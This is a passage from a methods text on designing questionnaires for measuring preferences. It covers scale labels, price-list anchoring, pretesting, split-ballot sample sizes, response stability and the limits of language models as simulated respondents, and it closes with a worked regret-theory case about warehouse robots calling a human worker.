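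Event splitting may also depend on the response mode. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger in which people valued a lottery with a 40% chance of 30 and a 60% chance of 20. They gave essentially the same value when the 60% chance of 20 was shown as two 30% chances of 20. But under the simple half-and-half rule, the split would lower the value only from 24.50 to 23.67, a difference that is easy to miss.

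The easiest precaution is to give each outcome the same number of entries in every problem. If one comparison needs five columns, all of them should have five, as in Loewenfeld and Zheng's second group. Lists of attributes need the same care, because splitting attributes can also reverse choices (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, 2015). In the smoke-filter survey, separate lines for children's asthma and adults' asthma could make health seem more important than a single line for both would. A survey meant to predict choices from a real display, such as an insurance page that lists several kinds of theft, should instead copy the display's categories.

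### Charts for some facts and not others

Tables like Guhling and Römeis's are partly charts, because the width of each column shows its probability while the payoffs are plain numbers. People can see at a glance which outcome is likelier but have to read the amounts to compare them, which may draw attention to the probabilities. The experiment could not test this because every version had the same kind of columns, but D'Ambrogio, Fei and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pixels to Preferences* that visual salience shapes economic choices beyond its effect on where people look.

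Charts can also improve reasoning. Keller and Wang (2017), in *Information Presentation in Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe an experiment in which visual displays and training helped people follow the sure-thing principle, which requires them to ignore outcomes that both options share. The Allais pattern violates this principle.

People sometimes miss information that a display contains. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer showed people how two investments would perform together. Those who read a description of the probabilities ignored whether the investments tended to rise and fall together, but those who sampled possible results one after another took this into account.

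The smoke-filter survey is more neutral if it charts both hospital admissions and electricity bills, or neither. Two charts can still favour one side if their axes differ. If the admissions axis runs from 290 to 410 and the bills axis starts at zero, a fall from 400 to 300 admissions fills most of its chart, while a $60 rise on a $1,500 bill is barely visible. If the designer has a good reason to chart only one attribute, a random half of the sample should see plain numbers for both.

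### Defaults, sliders and scale points

A *default* is the answer a form records if the person does nothing. Keller and Wang report Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's comparison of organ donation rules in Europe. In countries where people had to opt out of donating, between 85.9% and 99.98% counted as consenting, compared with between 4.25% and 27.5% where they had to opt in. After adjusting for other factors, there were 16.4 actual donations per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules. The default affected recorded consent far more than donations, so a questionnaire should not have a preselected answer unless the real decision has one.

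A slider with a visible handle has a default too. Suppose 90 of 100 people put a risk at 20%, and the other 10 press "next" without touching the slider. If the handle starts at 50, the average will be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23%. If it starts at zero, the average will be 18%. People who do move the handle may also stop too close to where it started, just as prices for the unpleasant sound stayed close to the first figure people saw. The designer can avoid both problems by hiding the handle until the person clicks on the line, and recording an untouched line as no answer.

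The designer of a rating scale has to choose how many points to offer and which to label. More points allow finer answers. On a 0%-to-100% scale with 11 points, someone who believes a risk is 14% can choose 10%, but with five points the nearest answer is 25%. Only a scale with an odd number of points has a middle answer. On a 20-point scale, for example, the midpoint falls between 10 and 11, so people who want no change have to choose an answer on one side of it.

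The meaning of a scale's middle point is often unclear. In *Improving the Measurement of Policy Preferences in Surveys*, Gschwend and Proksch (2010) gave 985 people in Germany an 11-point scale running from lower taxes with less social spending to more social spending with higher taxes. Everyone saw labels at the two ends, and a random half also saw the middle point labelled "things should remain the same". People who saw this label were more likely to say where the political parties stood. For someone who knew little about taxes and did not support the Left party, the researchers' model puts the chance of placing that party on the scale at 57% without the label and 66% with it.

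The label also changed where people placed themselves and the parties. There is some evidence that the new answers were better, since the distance between voters and parties became a slightly better predictor of how people would vote. But the label may also have changed answers by making the middle more attractive.

Labels can combine words with numbers. Keller and Wang describe a study by Budescu and colleagues in which people around the world understood statements about climate change more accurately when a phrase such as "very likely" came with its numerical range.

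A layout designed for a laptop may not work on a phone. A four-column table may show only its first two columns, and an 11-point scale may wrap onto two lines, so its midpoint is no longer in the middle. Guhling and Römeis warn that the position effects they report may differ on mobile screens. Comparing phone users with desktop users will not isolate the effect of the screen, because the two groups may also differ in age, income and where they answer. The designer can avoid the problem by using a layout that fits the smallest screen, or measure it by randomly assigning people to devices.

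### Price lists

To find the amount of money that someone values as much as a bet, a researcher can offer a *price list*, a table in which each row is a choice between the bet and a sure amount. The amounts rise down the table. For a 50% chance of $20, one person's answers might be:

| Sure amount | $2 | $4 | $6 | $8 | $10 | $12 | $14 | $16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Bet | Bet | Bet | Bet | Money | Money | Money | Money |

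This person switches between $8 and $10, so the indifference point lies between those amounts, and researchers usually record the midpoint, $9. If the researcher picks one row at random and carries out the person's choice in that row, the person does best by answering every row honestly. Each row is an ordinary choice, so people do not have to work out a selling price as they do under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism.

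However, the list supplies cues of its own. Shubatt and Yang found that people who cannot tell where a bet belongs tend to switch near the middle. If v is the person's true value, m is the middle of the list and k is the strength of the pull, the recorded value is

(1 − k) × v + k × m.

With a true value of $9 and a pull of 0.25, the range of the list has the following effect:

| Range of the list | Middle | Recorded value |
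|---|---|---|
| $0 to $10 | $5 | $8.00 |
| $0 to $18 | $9 | $9.00 |
| $0 to $40 | $20 | $11.75 |

A bet with an average payout of $10 is worth less than that in the first two lists but seems to be worth more in the third. An analyst could mistake this for a change in the person's attitude to risk.

The amount in the middle row can influence answers even if the range stays the same. A list of $1, $2, $3, $4, $5, $10, $15, $20 and $25 has $5 in the middle row, whereas nine equally spaced amounts from $1 to $25 would have $13 there. Someone who settles for the middle of the list will seem to value the bet at about $5 in the first case and $13 in the second.

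Shortening the list to keep the middle low loses information about people who value the bet highly. If the list ends at $8, a person who values the bet at $9 will choose the bet in every row, and the researcher will learn only that this person values it at more than $8.

A designer can measure the pull by giving random halves of the sample different lists. If the average answer is $9.00 with a list whose middle is $9, and $11.75 with a list whose middle is $20, the pull is (11.75 − 9.00)/(20 − 9) = 0.25. The formula then gives a true value of (11.75 − 0.25 × 20)/0.75 = $9. This correction assumes that the pull is equally strong in both lists, so the report should include the uncorrected averages too.

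### Earlier problems as cues for later ones

In a sequence of problems, an amount shown early can anchor later answers. When students heard three different sounds, the payment suggested for the first still influenced how much they asked to be paid for the third.

The other is a *range effect*, in which people judge an amount by its place among all the amounts they have seen. In its purest form, the judgment depends only on

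(amount − lowest amount)/(highest amount − lowest amount).

If people rated a $20 prize only by its position in the range of prizes, it would score (20 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 0.75 when prizes run from $5 to $25, but (20 − 5)/(105 − 5) = 0.15 when they run from $5 to $105. On a scale from 0 to 10, its rating would fall from 7.5 to 1.5. Real range effects are probably weaker, since people also know what $20 can buy. But adding one huge prize to make a study more exciting may still lower the ratings of all the others.

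Random order spreads anchoring across the problems, so no single problem always comes after a large amount. It cannot remove a range effect, because everyone sees the same set of amounts by the end. The designer can choose amounts close to those in the real decision. Showing the full range in the instructions also gives the first answers the same context as the last. To measure how much the range matters, the designer can have a separate, randomly assigned group answer the main problem within a narrower set of amounts.

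Closely related problems should be separated in the questionnaire. Keller and Wang note that some biases disappear when people see both versions of a problem and notice that they are equivalent. Guhling and Römeis never put two versions of the same problem in a row, and they found large event-splitting effects even though everyone saw all the versions. Humphrey randomised the order of the problems, which option appeared on top and whether the payoffs ran from left to right or right to left. He also repeated six problems to check whether people answered consistently.

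### Approaching a value from both sides

The starting figure matters most when a researcher searches for an indifference point step by step. In a rising series, the researcher offers $4 for a bet, then $5, then $6, until the person takes the money. In a falling series, the offers start at $16 and go down until the person prefers the bet. Someone who anchors on the first offer will value the bet too low in the rising series and too high in the falling series. Repeating the same answer out of habit causes the opposite errors. Averaging the two series can cancel either kind of error.

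Averaging does not help with a bias that is the same in both directions. Let v be the true value, e the error caused by the starting point and c a constant bias:

rising series: v + c − e

falling series: v + c + e

average: v + c

Suppose a bet is worth $10 to someone, the starting point pulls the answer by $2, and answering in dollars raises it by $3 because the person gives too much weight to the prize:

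| Errors present | Rising series | Falling series | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point only | $8 | $12 | $10 |
| Constant bias only | $13 | $13 | $13 |
| Both | $11 | $15 | $13 |

In the last row, half the gap between the two series is $2, which equals the size of the starting-point error. But neither the gap nor the average shows the $3 bias, and the second row looks perfectly reliable.

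The starting-point errors cancel only if they are equal in size. If answers are pulled a fifth of the way toward the first offer, starting at $4 lowers a $10 value to $8.80 and starting at $20 raises it to $12, so the average is $10.40. The two starting points should be about equally far from the likely value, which a small pilot study can estimate. A person who does both series may also remember where they stopped the first time. Giving each series to a random half of the sample avoids this, but it corrects only the group's average.

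To detect the constant bias, the researcher needs a question without that bias. In this example, the researcher could later offer the person a single choice between the bet and $11.50. Someone whose prices for the bet average $13 should choose the bet, so if most people with such prices take the money, their prices are probably too high.

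## Testing a draft and reading the signs of failure

The wording, facts, layout and order of the draft smoke-filter survey all rest on guesses about how people will react. It makes sense to start with cheap tests for major faults, because there is little point in recruiting 800 people to compare two versions of a question if both confuse people.

A designer can begin alone with a checklist, such as the widely used Question Appraisal System, which has 27 yes-or-no checks for problems like vague words, hidden assumptions and difficult sums. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on such methods. In one comparison, the checklist found more problems than either informal expert review or interviews with respondents. In other comparisons, checklists were worse than experts at spotting what people would misunderstand, and worse than interviews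 at predicting problems in the real survey.

### Listening to people answer

In a *think-aloud interview*, a person answers the draft in front of an interviewer, saying whatever comes to mind, and the interviewer then asks follow-up questions, called *probes*. Someone reading about the filter might say, "Sixty dollars more on every bill is a lot," and vote against it. The draft gave the cost as $60 a year, but this person is billed monthly and took it to mean $60 a month. In the data, the misreading would be hidden, because the vote would look like any other vote against the filter.

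A few interviews are enough to find common misreadings. If a share q of people misread a question, the chance that at least one of n interviewees misreads it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 15 interviews, the chance is 79% for a misreading that affects one person in ten and 54% for one that affects one in twenty. A sample this small can show that a misreading happens, but not how common it is.

Interviewers can also create the misreadings they are looking for. *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews* (Conrad and colleagues, 2025) analysed 67 interviews that tested a health questionnaire. Some people got leading probes that suggested an unlikely reading. For example, after a question about women voicing their opinions to men, the interviewer asked whether they had thought only of opinions on matters affecting the women's families. People accepted such readings as their only one 38.6% of the time, whereas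 others who were asked openly how they had understood the same questions gave only those readings 9.6% of the time. People without a bachelor's degree were especially likely to agree with a leading probe.

The researchers chose unlikely interpretations on purpose, so an ordinary leading probe may do less harm. But "What did the $60 mean to you?" is as easy to ask as "Did you think it was $60 a month?", and it doesn't supply the answer.

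Interviews are poor at finding influences that people don't notice. A student who has just priced a keyboard is unlikely to mention that her social security number affected the price. Thinking aloud also slows people down, so in the interview they may carefully read a paragraph that they would skip at home.

### A small pilot

In a pilot, perhaps 50 to 100 people from the target population complete the whole questionnaire under real conditions, on their own phones and without an interviewer. The designer then checks whether many of them gave up on the same screen, finished implausibly fast, or chose the same end of a scale. These signs help locate a problem but don't explain it. If a fifth of the sample quits at a price list, they may be confused, bored or unable to see the last column, and two or three more interviews about that page may show which.

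Pilots also help designers choose problems. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) chose moral dilemmas to repeat in a study of kidney transplants by picking ones on which people in a pilot had disagreed to varying degrees. If 98% of people choose the same option, the problem shows little about how they trade one thing against another, although it may still reveal who is not paying attention.

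A pilot can run smoothly even if everyone misunderstands the question in the same way. A pilot is also too small to compare two wordings. With 50 people per version, a real difference between 50% and 60% support would reach statistical significance only about one time in six.

### How many people a split-ballot experiment needs

A *split-ballot experiment* gives different versions of a question to random halves of the sample. The necessary sample depends on the smallest difference the designer wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares who would choose an option under each version. The number of people needed for each version is approximately

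n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions do not differ. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% *power*. For 50% against 60%, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the designer should plan for about 390 people per version. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 per version, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample. The table adds two comparisons from the smoke-filter survey, where support might be 58% under the short description and either 45% or 56% under the long one.

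| Support under the two versions | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 45% and 58% | 230 |
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 56% and 58% | 9,600 |

Few councils can afford the 19,200 respondents needed to detect a two-point difference, and few would need to detect one that small. The designer should decide in advance how large a difference would change what the council does, and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

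A nonsignificant result does not show that the versions are equivalent. If 390 people see each version and support is exactly 50% in both, the true difference could still be about seven points in either direction. The report should give this margin.

Testing many changes also produces false alarms. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, so the designer should name the most important comparison beforehand. Two changes can still be tested on the same sample. If the survey randomly assigns the short or long description and separately randomizes which plan comes first, all 780 people count in both comparisons. This design is much weaker at showing whether the order matters more with one description than with the other.

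Split ballots can detect influences that nobody would mention in an interview, but only those that differ between the versions the designer thought to write. They also provide little information about individuals. Support of 50% could mean that half the city firmly wants the filter and half firmly opposes it, or that everybody is guessing.

### What repeated answers reveal

Asking the same people again can separate firm opinions from guesses. If half firmly support the filter and half firmly oppose it, nearly everyone will give the same answer twice. If they are all guessing, only about half will.

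Most cases lie in between, and a simple model helps in reading them. Suppose each person has a stable preference between two options, but each answer departs from it with probability e, through inattention, a passing mood or a slip. Two answers agree if both match the preference or both depart from it:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e².

Solving for e gives

e = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2.

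If 80% of repeated answers agree, the error rate e is (1 − √0.6)/2, or about 11%. This is lower than the 20% disagreement rate because each disagreement involves two answers, and either could be the error.

This also limits how well anyone can predict the answers. Even a perfect model, based on every person's stable preference, would predict only about 89% of single answers. A researcher whose model predicts 86% may therefore have little left to explain.

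| Repeated answers that agree | Departure rate e | Best possible prediction of single answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% |
| 70% | 18% | 82% |
| 60% | 28% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same departure rate on every item, that preferences do not change between the two occasions, and that one departure does not make another more likely. Real respondents will break these assumptions to some extent. Suppose 60% of people always answer according to their preferences and the other 40% guess at random. Agreement is still 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, but the best possible prediction is 80% instead of 89%. People who remember and repeat their first answer will make e look too small, while people whose preferences change will make it look too large. Leaving a few days between the questions makes people less likely to remember their answers but gives their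 preferences more time to change.

Keswani and colleagues measured such departures in 404 people, who decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six dilemmas appeared twice in each of three to five sessions, with the facts and patients reordered each time so that people would not recognise the repeats. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. With these values for e, two answers to the same dilemma would disagree 11% to 32% of the time under the simple model.

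For people who are very unsure, the measure understates the problem, because their "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who chose six answers by coin toss would appear to depart from their usual answer 34% of the time, on average, although the true figure is 50%. The 404 people were also the most persistent of the 1,410 who took part.

An earlier and smaller study suggests that carelessness is not the main reason people change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave kidney dilemmas to 52 people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in three easy dilemmas and 86% to 88% of the time in three hard ones. Only five people never changed an answer. Everyone had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental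 selections explain little of the inconsistency. People also weren't rushing when they departed from their usual answer. In one hard dilemma, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking once is enough when the answer is likely to be clear, or when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable. For hard questions with serious consequences, they recommend repeating the question at different times. A "no preference" option would help too, since a person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick a different one each time without being inconsistent.

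High agreement between repeated items does not prove that a question is good. Repeated items measure how much answers vary, and a bias that affects every answer equally does not add to the variation. For example, someone who overprices long shots because the question asks for an answer in dollars will probably do so again next week.

### Asking in a second response mode

A second response mode can expose such a bias, for example by having people choose between options they have already priced. Some conflict between choices and prices is normal, and repeated items show how much to expect. Suppose choices depart from a stable preference 11% of the time and the order of two prices departs from it 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, the two modes will conflict when exactly one of them departs:

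0.11 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.89 = 0.15.

Noise could easily explain conflicting answers from 17% of people, but if 40% give them, at least one of the modes is probably changing the answers systematically. To tell noise from a systematic effect, the designer has to repeat some choices and some prices. This lengthens the questionnaire, so repeating two or three problems in each mode is a reasonable compromise.

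Asking the question in a second mode won't reveal a fault that both modes share. If the survey leaves out the jobs at the power station, people will ignore them whether they vote on the filter or state what they would pay for it.

### What to do when the answers disagree

If two versions of an item still give different results after testing has removed the obvious faults, the designer can drop the item, average the answers, report the range, show respondents the conflict, or report that respondents have no settled preference. It is best to write down the choice before seeing the results, because it is tempting to drop whichever version gave the unwelcome answer.

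Dropping an item is defensible when interviews show that people misunderstood it or when other items cover the same ground, but not merely because answers to it are unstable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line between two options. A questionnaire that keeps only the easy cases will produce very stable answers but reveal little about trade-offs.

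*Averaging* works when errors are likely to cancel, as with a rising and a falling series of offers that start equally far from the true value. It also works when errors are random. If each answer has an 11% chance of departing from a person's stable preference, the majority of three independent answers will depart from it only about 3.5% of the time. Averaging doesn't help when one wording makes people think about health and the other about bills, because the result doesn't describe anyone's view.

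*Reporting the range* is suitable when the versions are equally reasonable and the people using the results can work with a range. If support for the filter is 62% under one description and 70% under the other, the council can expect a majority either way. If support ranges from 45% to 58%, the council cannot tell from the survey which side would win.

*Showing respondents the conflict* is appropriate when the researcher wants to learn their considered view. The screen might say, "You chose the filter, but you gave a higher price to the new park. Would you like to change one answer, both or neither?" Without the "neither" option, people may change an answer just to look consistent. The researcher should keep the original answers and should not use this method to forecast a vote.

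A revised answer is not always better than the original. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers the ones to use, or they may have been tired, and the earlier answers would be better. A researcher can't tell which from the choices alone, so one who expects people to change their answers should ask them why.

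*Reporting no settled preference* is the honest course when people's repeated answers agree about as often as chance would predict, or when the conflict persists after people have seen and understood it. This is a finding about the public, and a council can act on it by trying the filter before committing to it.

A result close to 50% does not by itself justify that conclusion. In one of the hard kidney dilemmas, people chose patient A 52.9% of the time and gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues say this instability makes it hard to be certain that people prefer A. But departures from the usual answer that are equally likely in both directions shrink a majority without reversing it, and correcting for them would raise A's share to about 54%. The small sample is a bigger problem, because with 52 people the margin of error could be as large as 14 points.

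### Language models as stand-in respondents

Testing on people takes time and money, so researchers have begun to test drafts on large language models first. A model can review the questions, as an expert would, or answer them as a simulated respondent.

Language models are useful reviewers of draft questions, but they miss some faults. Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026), in *LLMs for survey pretesting*, planted faults in 20 questions and had models look for them. With the best instructions, models found 75% of the faults and raised few false alarms. Checking a whole questionnaire took under an hour and cost a few dollars. Results depended heavily on the instructions and the model. Roberts and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the 27-item checklist to 118 questions drafted by students. It found fewer problems than the students found in their own questions, and the students found fewer than an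 expert did. The model was especially likely to miss questions that tempt people to give a socially acceptable answer. Adhikari, Cannanure and colleagues (2025) used language models to adapt an American climate survey for South Africa, and 116 South Africans rated the adapted questions slightly more favourably than the originals.

To test fairly how well a model can stand in for survey respondents, researchers need questions whose results it cannot have seen in training. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used 22 questions new to a yearly survey of the Baltimore area. They had GPT-4.1 play each of 1,271 people from the previous year's survey, giving it that person's background and answers to 258 earlier questions. They registered its predictions before 1,161 real residents answered the new questions.

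The table shows how closely the model's ranking of the questions matched the residents', where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing random halves of the human sample shows how good a match could be.

| Questions ranked by | Model and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
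| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model therefore predicted quite well which questions would get high answers and which would divide the city from the county. But designers run pilots largely to see how answers spread out, and the model predicted this badly. In its simulation, 85% of residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. It also predicted that only 4% would know nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood, when 56% knew nothing about it. A designer relying on the model might have left out a "don't know" option that more than half the sample needed. Bafna and colleagues did not test whether simulated respondents can reveal misunderstandings.

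Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found the same lack of variety when they compared 1,300 simulated people with 6,245 real adults on 14 questions about digital skills. Real people chose the lowest category in 13.7% to 21.5% of their answers, and simulated people in 0.2% to 0.3%. Changing the instructions, the order of the categories or the personal details did not fix this. The simulated answers were still highly consistent with one another, so a designer who checked only consistency would have considered the pilot a success. That designer might also have deleted the lowest category, which many real people need.

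Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked simulated people to tick all the options that applied to them. With two of the five models, none of up to 500 simulated Americans had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents had. Doudkin also asked the models directly what share of the population would tick each option. These estimates differed from the real figures by an average of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels. Even when a simulated panel matches published totals, the model may only be reproducing rough information about public opinion, without imitating how individuals answer.

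Doudkin's simulated people had only four characteristics each, so they were unsurprisingly less varied than real people. Bafna's had hundreds of earlier answers but still varied too little. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are well behind the best current models, and newer ones may do better. Finding out would require a new comparison with people, because better reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at imitating a hurried person who misreads a bill.

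Simulated respondents are particularly unsuited to measuring how often people change their answers. Six of the Baltimore questions repeated ones from the previous year, and every simulated resident with an earlier answer on file gave that answer again, which would imply that e is zero.

Models may be more helpful in choosing which wordings to compare. Bafna and colleagues cite work in which models predicted the direction and relative size of effects in survey experiments but systematically overestimated their size, so a designer should not use a predicted effect to set the sample size. If the model predicts a ten-point difference and the real one is five points, an experiment with 390 people per version will detect the real difference less than a third of the time.

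Simulation fits best at the start of testing, alongside the checklist. It can flag questions that may get the same answer from everyone, which the designer can then check first in interviews. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, want people involved in every step that uses AI. Simulated answers should also stay out of the final data, a rule that *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) follows in a simulated pilot of a survey on disaster preparedness. Even if simulation reveals no problem with the smoke-filter question, the designer still has to find out whether people think they would pay the $60 every month.

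## A worked case: measuring regret in a choice between a robot and a person

Jiang and Wang wanted warehouse robots to decide before each pick whether to try it or call their human co-worker for help, and to make that choice the way the worker would. In their example, robots pick items off shelves while the worker stays at a station. A robot can recognise an item and estimate its chance of picking it up, but its gripper is clumsy, and a dropped item costs money. The worker always succeeds, but calling the worker also costs money, because the worker has to leave other tasks and walk to the shelf.

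Suppose a dropped item costs $180 and the worker's help costs $100 (all dollar amounts in the warehouse examples are invented). If p is the robot's chance of success, the possible results are:

| | Robot would succeed (probability p) | Robot would fail (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tries | $0 | −$180 |
| Worker helps | −$100 | −$100 |

Letting the robot try costs (1 − p) × $180 on average, which is less than $100 if p is above 44%. A robot that considered only cost would try above that threshold and call for help below it, but a worker might switch at 60% or 30%. To copy a particular worker, the robot needs a formula for that worker's preferences, fitted to their questionnaire answers.

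### Regret as a cost

Jiang and Wang based their formula on regret theory. One of its founding papers, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982), starts from the fact that people sometimes learn after a decision that another option would have turned out better. This can feel like a loss, and people who expect this feeling may give up some money to avoid it. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a similar theory the same year.

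In the warehouse, either decision can lead to regret. If the worker comes and the robot would have succeeded, the $100 was wasted. If the robot tries and drops the item, the result is $80 worse than if the worker had come.

As in the earlier choices between A, B and C, squaring these differences gives the larger ones extra weight. When p is 4/9, the two options cost the same on average. The case for the robot is 4/9 × 100² = 4,444 and the case against it is 5/9 × 80² = 3,556, so the person lets it try. If help costs only $18 and the robot succeeds 90% of the time, the average costs are again equal, but the case for the robot is 0.9 × 18² = 292 and the case against it is 0.1 × 162² = 2,624, so the person calls the worker. Regret can therefore lead the same person to take a risk when help is expensive and avoid one when a cheap call would prevent a rare but costly accident.

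The evidence for regret theory is mixed. *The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion* describes experiments in which both regret theory and prospect theory helped to explain people's choices, but the side-by-side effects in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* went against regret theory.

### From an indifference point to an equation

Jiang and Wang write each cost as a negative fraction of the largest loss in the questionnaire. Let x_r be the cost of a dropped item and x_h the cost of the human worker. The function Q gives the weight of a difference between two results, and w(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p. The robot's advantage over the worker is then

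e = w(p) × Q(0 − x_h) + [1 − w(p)] × Q(x_r − x_h).

The first term covers the case where the robot would succeed, and the second covers the case where it would fail. The person prefers the robot if e is positive and the worker if e is negative.

Nobody can observe e directly, but it is zero when the person likes both options equally. Q also treats gains and losses symmetrically, so Q(0 − x_h) = −Q(x_h). Putting both facts into the equation gives

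[1 − w(p)] × Q(x_r − x_h) = w(p) × Q(x_h),

and therefore

Q(x_r − x_h) = [w(p) / (1 − w(p))] × Q(x_h).

The questionnaire is based on this equation. The researcher fixes the two costs and changes the robot's chance of success until the respondent is indifferent between the robot and the person. If the value of Q at x_h is already known, the equation gives its value at x_r − x_h. The researcher then uses that value as the known one for the next pair of costs.

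For a simple illustration, take a person who weights probabilities at face value, so w(p) = p, and for whom Q is a straight line, so regret plays no part. Q has no natural unit, so the chain can start at Q(−0.5) = −0.5. In the first row of Jiang and Wang's table, x_r is −0.9 and x_h is −0.5. This person is indifferent when p/(1 − p) = 0.4/0.5, which makes p about .44:

Q(−0.4) = (.444/.556) × (−0.5) = −0.4.

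In the second row, x_r is −1.0 and x_h is −0.4, and the indifference point is .60:

Q(−0.6) = (.60/.40) × (−0.4) = −0.6.

Suppose each recorded probability is .05 too high. The first step gives Q(−0.4) = (.494/.506) × (−0.5) = −0.49, and the second gives Q(−0.6) = (.65/.35) × (−0.49) = −0.91. The second value is about 50% too large in magnitude because the errors from the two steps multiply. The next table shows the effect of the same error across all eight rows.

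| x_r | x_h | Value to find | Correct p | Q with the correct p | Q if every p is .05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.5 | Q(−0.4) | .444 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| −1.0 | −0.4 | Q(−0.6) | .600 | −0.60 | −0.91 |
| −0.9 | −0.6 | Q(−0.3) | .333 | −0.30 | −0.56 |
| −1.0 | −0.3 | Q(−0.7) | .700 | −0.70 | −1.69 |
| −0.9 | −0.7 | Q(−0.2) | .222 | −0.20 | −0.63 |
| −1.0 | −0.2 | Q(−0.8) | .800 | −0.80 | −3.59 |
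| −0.9 | −0.8 | Q(−0.1) | .111 | −0.10 | −0.69 |
| −1.0 | −0.1 | Q(−0.9) | .900 | −0.90 | −13.10 |

By the last row the value is more than 14 times too large. This person feels no regret, but large differences seem to have enormous weight, the pattern regret theory predicts. A slight distrust of robots could produce this error if it led people to want a success rate five points higher before they were indifferent.

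Two things limit the damage. Random errors partly cancel, so if the first probability is .05 too high and the second .05 too low, Q(−0.6) is still almost exactly right. Jiang and Wang also tried many versions of w and kept the pair of functions that best fitted each person's answers, so a constant shift in the probabilities can end up in w instead of Q. The fitted model may then predict well, but it will represent distrust of robots as a peculiar way of weighing probabilities.

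Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023) avoid part of the problem in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*. They tested 1,004 people online with a method that also relies on p/(1 − p). For each person, they first found a series of outcomes equally spaced in value, then measured four points on Q, each against the same reference difference. An error in one point doesn't affect the next, although errors can still build up in the series of outcomes. The method also separates how people value money from how they feel about missing out on it. Jiang and Wang apply Q directly to money, so a bend in their curve could reflect either.

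The averages in that study seemed to support regret theory, but most individuals did not show the curvature the theory requires. This is a problem for anyone who wants a robot to copy one particular worker.

### The problem on the screen

Jiang and Wang present the decision in the upper part of their screen and use its title to ask the person directly to choose an option. The compatibility principle calls for this because the robot will face the same question.

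*The options keep the labels "Robot" and "Human"*, also for compatibility. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would have removed any prejudice for or against robots, but the worker's opinion of robots is part of what the robot should copy. Jiang and Wang put *the word "economically"* into the question to keep that opinion from outweighing the costs and probabilities. However, a person asked to judge economically may set aside the regret that the study is meant to measure.

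Each option has a single cell containing all its outcomes and probabilities, which prevents event splitting. For neutrality, bar charts show both the costs and the probabilities, whereas many earlier experiments drew only the probabilities.

Jiang and Wang also display each option's expected value on the screen. In pilot tests without it, people tried to work it out in their heads, so showing it saves effort. They also considered showing it neutral, because regret theory is a rival to expected utility theory, and the simplest version of expected utility theory relies on expected value.

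The second reason concerns fairness between theories, which does not make a question neutral between answers. A number labelled "expected value" can look like the correct answer, especially to engineering students who have just heard the experimenter explain the concept. The word "economically" adds to this impression. A worker deciding whether to help a robot would not normally see such a number either, so here simplicity conflicts with compatibility. Leaving the number out would not have been clearly better, since the pilot participants were calculating it anyway, some perhaps wrongly.

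The hardest conflict was between simplicity and neutrality. A block comparing the two options saves people arithmetic but may prime them to think about regret. Jiang and Wang kept the block but moved it to the right margin, because research on web pages had found that people pay little attention to that area unless they need the content.

This compromise works only if the people who need the block look at it and the others don't, because reading it can save effort but also primes the reader. Visitors to a website may skip the margin because it often holds advertisements, but participants in an experiment have reason to think everything on the screen matters. Jiang and Wang did not track where people looked or remove the block for some of them, so its effect is unknown.

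### The answers and their order

In the lower part of the screen, people rate three statements: that they prefer the robot, that they like both options equally, and that they prefer the human. Each rating scale has five levels from 0 to 1, labelled with both words and numbers. The design comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can partly belong to a category. Someone who leans slightly towards the robot might rate the first statement 0.75, the second 0.5 and the third 0.

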